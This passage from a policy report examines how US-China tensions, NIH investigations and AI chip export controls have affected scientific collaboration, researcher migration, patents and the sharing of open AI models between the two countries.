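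NeurIPS apologised four days later and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The current rule, on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, bars only people and organisations on a much narrower list, whose assets the US government has blocked. (The page places the office that keeps this list in the State Department. It belongs to the Treasury.)

After the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential professional body, still refuses to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists' work. It had earlier withdrawn funding for scientists who wanted to attend. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers, for fear that submitting would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. The year before, Chinese researchers had presented more papers at NeurIPS than Americans. Chinese scientific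 bodies also asked the organisers of domestic conferences how to make their events more competitive.

This is the clearest case of an export control list disrupting AI research, though it involved one conference and the US government had not asked for the ban. It also shows that a mistake can do lasting damage when the people affected already expect to be excluded.

### Counting joint papers

The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell between 2018 and 2025, even though the number of these papers rose. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, counted about 604,000 Chinese papers in 2018, of which 464,000 had only Chinese authors. In 2025 there were 1.31 million, of which 1.08 million had only Chinese authors. Papers with foreign co-authors therefore rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, but their share fell from 23% to 18% because the number of papers with only Chinese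 authors more than doubled.

The share fell in every field Wagner examined, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, materials science and physics, the fields that worry American security officials most. It fell by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If fear of security rules were the main cause, the share should have fallen most in the sensitive fields. Wagner concludes that researchers keep the partnerships they value most and drop the others. But the figures cover partners from all countries, so a Chinese computer scientist who replaced an American co-author with a British one would not change them.

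Wagner also looked for signs that Chinese computer scientists now avoid military-sounding words. In a sample of several thousand papers, "jamming" became half as common in Chinese work after 2018 but nearly five times as common worldwide. Other terms provide little evidence of avoidance, so the overall case is thin. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese papers, but "face recognition" declined no faster than elsewhere. Mentions of drones rose sevenfold, which would be unlikely if researchers were trying to hide military uses.

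Judging whether two countries work together less than they might requires an estimate of how much joint work to expect. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to estimate how many papers each pair of countries would write together if every country kept its total of foreign collaborations but chose its partners at random. This estimate accounts for size, which strongly affects raw counts of joint papers. In 2021 France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but those papers made up about 5% of Italy's foreign collaborations and 15% of Tunisia's.

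By this standard, research collaboration between the United States and China has been weakening since the 2000s, although the number of papers they wrote together kept growing. Researchers in the two countries also cite each other less than expected. The score measures how unlikely the shortfall is to be due to chance, not how many papers are missing. It shows that the separation began long before the chip controls.

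In AI research, Britain and Germany drew closer to the United States and further from China, while South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and India did the reverse. South Korean and Taiwanese companies make most of the world's advanced memory and processors, so American chip policy depends heavily on two places whose AI researchers were drawing closer to China. France, Japan, Canada and a few others drew closer to both powers, and their researchers could pass ideas between the two if direct contact failed.

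Fewer counts cover recent years. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between China and the United States. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number of joint AI papers grew about fourfold from 2010 to 2021 but by only 2.1% in the final year. Even that small rise seems inconsistent with Zhang's peak in 2019. The two sources may have used different databases, or one may have measured a share and the other a number.

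### Scientists under suspicion

The best evidence about causes comes from studies that follow individual scientists, but those studies examine the effects of suspicion toward people with Chinese ties, not the effects of export controls. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, called on universities to investigate undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned links with China.

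*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. Relative to the second group, the first group published about 2% fewer papers after the investigations began, and citations of its papers fell by about 10%. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. In interviews, several scientists said they had become less willing to start projects with Chinese colleagues. New projects take years to produce papers, so the long-term loss could be larger.

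Funding and research topics changed too. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison across science and engineering. After 2019, scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than comparable scientists with other foreign co-authors. Many of them changed topics, as the MIT professor Gang Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Changing topics reduced the loss of funding in some fields but not in those the paper calls high-risk, which include digital hardware. This is weak evidence that chip research suffered most, because the paper defined high-risk fields as those where more scientists had stopped publishing, so they were already doing badly.

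Using CVs that academics had posted online, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Building a Wall Around Science* that after 2016 ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4% less likely to stay in the country after graduating. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8–11% less productive, while the productivity of researchers in China fell little or not at all. Scientists in China also cited American work less, especially recent work, but American scientists cited Chinese work about as often as before.

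Flynn and colleagues had to guess ethnicity from names, and people who post their CVs may not be typical. Still, the pattern suggests that the harm from a colder relationship does not fall mainly on China. The effects began around 2016, before most of the formal policies. They also reached people with no professional ties to China, and Chinese applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. This suggests that many people responded to hostility rather than to any particular rule.

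Most top AI researchers of Chinese origin who were already working in the United States stayed there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 such researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and had had papers accepted by NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. Even a few departures can matter, since one of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

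A bigger worry is that fewer researchers may move from China to the United States. Chinese institutions employed 11% of the top researchers in the 2019 sample and 28% in a similar 2022 sample, partly because more Chinese graduates had stayed at home. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it was now very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University.

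### Patents and the science behind them

Companies pass on knowledge when they patent abroad, because a patent must describe how the invention works. In *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied foreign patent applications from 2015 to 2020. In fields affected by the conflict between China and the United States, Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9% to 40%, depending on the statistical method, relative to Chinese applications to the European and international patent offices.

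Those fields were only 8.6% of the total, and Chinese patent applications in the United States barely changed across all fields. The study also classed fields as affected based on whether their applications fell after January 2018, when the United States imposed its first tariffs, so it was bound to find a fall in them. The same method produced another group of fields in which applications rose by almost as much. Tariffs alone also give companies less reason to patent abroad, so applications could fall even if no engineer lost touch with foreign research.

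*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* examines how much Chinese inventors still depend on American science. It matches scientific phrases in 6.7 million Chinese patents to earlier research papers that contain them, and records where the papers' authors worked. The American share of this linked science fell from 32% in 2000 to 17% in 2025, while the Chinese share rose from 1% to 26%, overtaking the American share in 2021. By 2025 China also led in AI and semiconductors, but not in high-performance computing, quantum technology or biotechnology.

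The paper concludes that restricting access to American science no longer gives Washington much leverage. These shares are not enough to support that conclusion. An inventor can use the same phrase as a scientific paper without having read it. China also publishes far more papers than it did in 2000, so more of the papers containing a given phrase will be Chinese, even if the inventor learned the idea from an American.

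A second, more persuasive test records the country where each phrase first appeared. Among ideas at most ten years old when the patent application was filed, China's share rose from 7% to 46% and the American share fell from 21% to 12%. Among older ideas, 41% came from the United States and 3% from China. Chinese inventors evidently still build on older American ideas, but those are already public and the US government cannot withdraw them. The shift towards Chinese science began two decades before the chip controls, so the controls cannot have started it.

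### Whether the chip controls are to blame

No study here isolates the effect of the AI chip controls on research collaboration. Most of the data end before the controls could have had much effect, and the studies with newer data do not separate the effect of the controls from that of other events at the time.

| Study | What it examines | Starting point | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallo and colleagues | Long-term trend in AI papers | 1990 | 2021 |
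| Flynn and colleagues | General US–China tensions | 2016 | 2019 (students) |
| Yang and colleagues | Tariffs and technology restrictions | January 2018 | 2020 |
| Jia and colleagues | NIH investigations | August 2018 | 2021 |
| Li and colleagues | General US–China tensions | 2019 | 2023 |
| Wagner | Trend in China's foreign co-authorship | 2018 | 2025 |

Several other causes overlap with export controls. Between 2018 and 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, brought 77 cases, and many of those against researchers collapsed. In 2018, the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in sensitive subjects. The pandemic then closed borders, and Sheehan and Zhuang reported that in December 2025 daily flights between the United States and China were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic number.

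China has also discouraged exchange. In March 2020 the government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals, which could reduce the number of joint papers even without any American action. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, says that strict data rules and political controls make foreign researchers hesitant to commit to working in China.

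The first AI chip rule's effect on research collaboration is hard to measure because two other changes happened around the same time. The Justice Department had ended the China Initiative eight months before the rule, and China reopened its borders soon after it. Both changes should have helped collaboration recover just as the chip rule might have begun to harm it.

Cao and colleagues found a drop in collaboration between companies on the Entity List and American inventors, which is the closest evidence to a direct link between export controls and reduced collaboration. But being put on the Entity List is much more severe than having trouble buying chips, so the result may not apply to an ordinary university department. The chip controls have probably added to the suspicion that keeps researchers apart, though joint work in AI would very likely have slowed without them.

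### Open models in place of joint work

People in China and the United States still learn from each other's work. Developers had made more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen by October 2025, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), and many American start-ups build on Qwen or Kimi. Chinese companies also still recruit abroad. ByteDance, for example, had a booth at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

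Training methods also spread between countries. DeepSeek published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from the answers that score above the group's average. It takes less computing because it doesn't need a second model to estimate how well the first is doing. Meta's researchers have used GRPO, and Jerry Tworek, then a research leader at OpenAI, said it had "in a large way accelerated" reinforcement learning research at most American laboratories.

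The chip shortage may even have encouraged this openness. Hugging Face argues that laboratories with few chips gain from building on one another's models, and notes that DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 to turn its V3 model into R1. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's founder was committed to open source anyway, and companies also publish models to win customers.

A published model can be better than a joint paper for someone who only wants to use the results, since it requires no Chinese contacts, but it is a weaker substitute for doing research together. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues) reports that joint work has more impact. Wagner's figures suggest the same for science in general. Chinese papers with foreign co-authors receive 1.7 to 1.9 times the world average of citations for their field and year, while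 papers with only Chinese authors reached the average around 2024.

These comparisons exaggerate the benefit of collaboration if the best scientists find foreign partners most easily. Jia and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following the same scientists over time, and they too found that citations fell when working with China became risky. They also found that scientists did not easily replace Chinese partners with other foreign ones.

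Open publication also depends on what companies choose to release. The leading American laboratories keep their best models closed, so Chinese researchers get less from open publication than they contribute. Alibaba has now also withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. If other Chinese companies do the same, the two research communities will have less to share at a time when they also have fewer personal contacts.

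### Know-how with military uses

Supporters of limits on collaboration argue that visiting researchers learn things a finished paper leaves out, such as which experiments failed and how to get good results from difficult equipment. Those who work at a university with military ties can take that knowledge into weapons research. The worry has a reasonable basis. Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology have long-standing ties to China's defence industry. Flynn and colleagues, who document the harm to science, also accept that many American policies were a response to forced technology transfer and significant corporate espionage.

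Public evidence that academic collaboration itself gave the Chinese military important know-how is much weaker. H. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that the campaign had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China prematurely. The NIH investigations mostly concerned scientists who had failed to disclose foreign support, which doesn't show that they passed on know-how. CSIS says that reducing China's access to cutting-edge research may be desirable for national security whatever the wider effects, but this is a judgement about risk rather than evidence of a leak.

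However, prosecutions are a poor test of the claim. Sharing know-how from publishable research is usually legal, so the most worrying exchanges might break no law. Intelligence agencies may also keep their best examples secret. The lack of public cases is a reason to doubt that the problem is large, but it doesn't prove that there is no problem.

A ban on joint research would protect more knowledge in some fields than in others. The builders of ChatBIT, a military tool, did not need to work with Meta because they could download its model. SMIC made progress while foreign engineers serviced its machines, which suggests that more of the knowledge in chipmaking lies in practical skill. A university laboratory that develops new ways of making chips is therefore a better target for restrictions than one that studies how language models learn.

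The Quincy Institute recommends this kind of selective approach in *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, partly because contact lets Americans see what a rival can do. *Science* reported in 2026 that some members of Congress had proposed going much further and banning all research collaboration between the two countries. Such a ban would stop joint work on dentistry as well as chips. It would also cut Americans off from Chinese colleagues at a time when far more of the new ideas in Chinese patents originate in China than in the United States.
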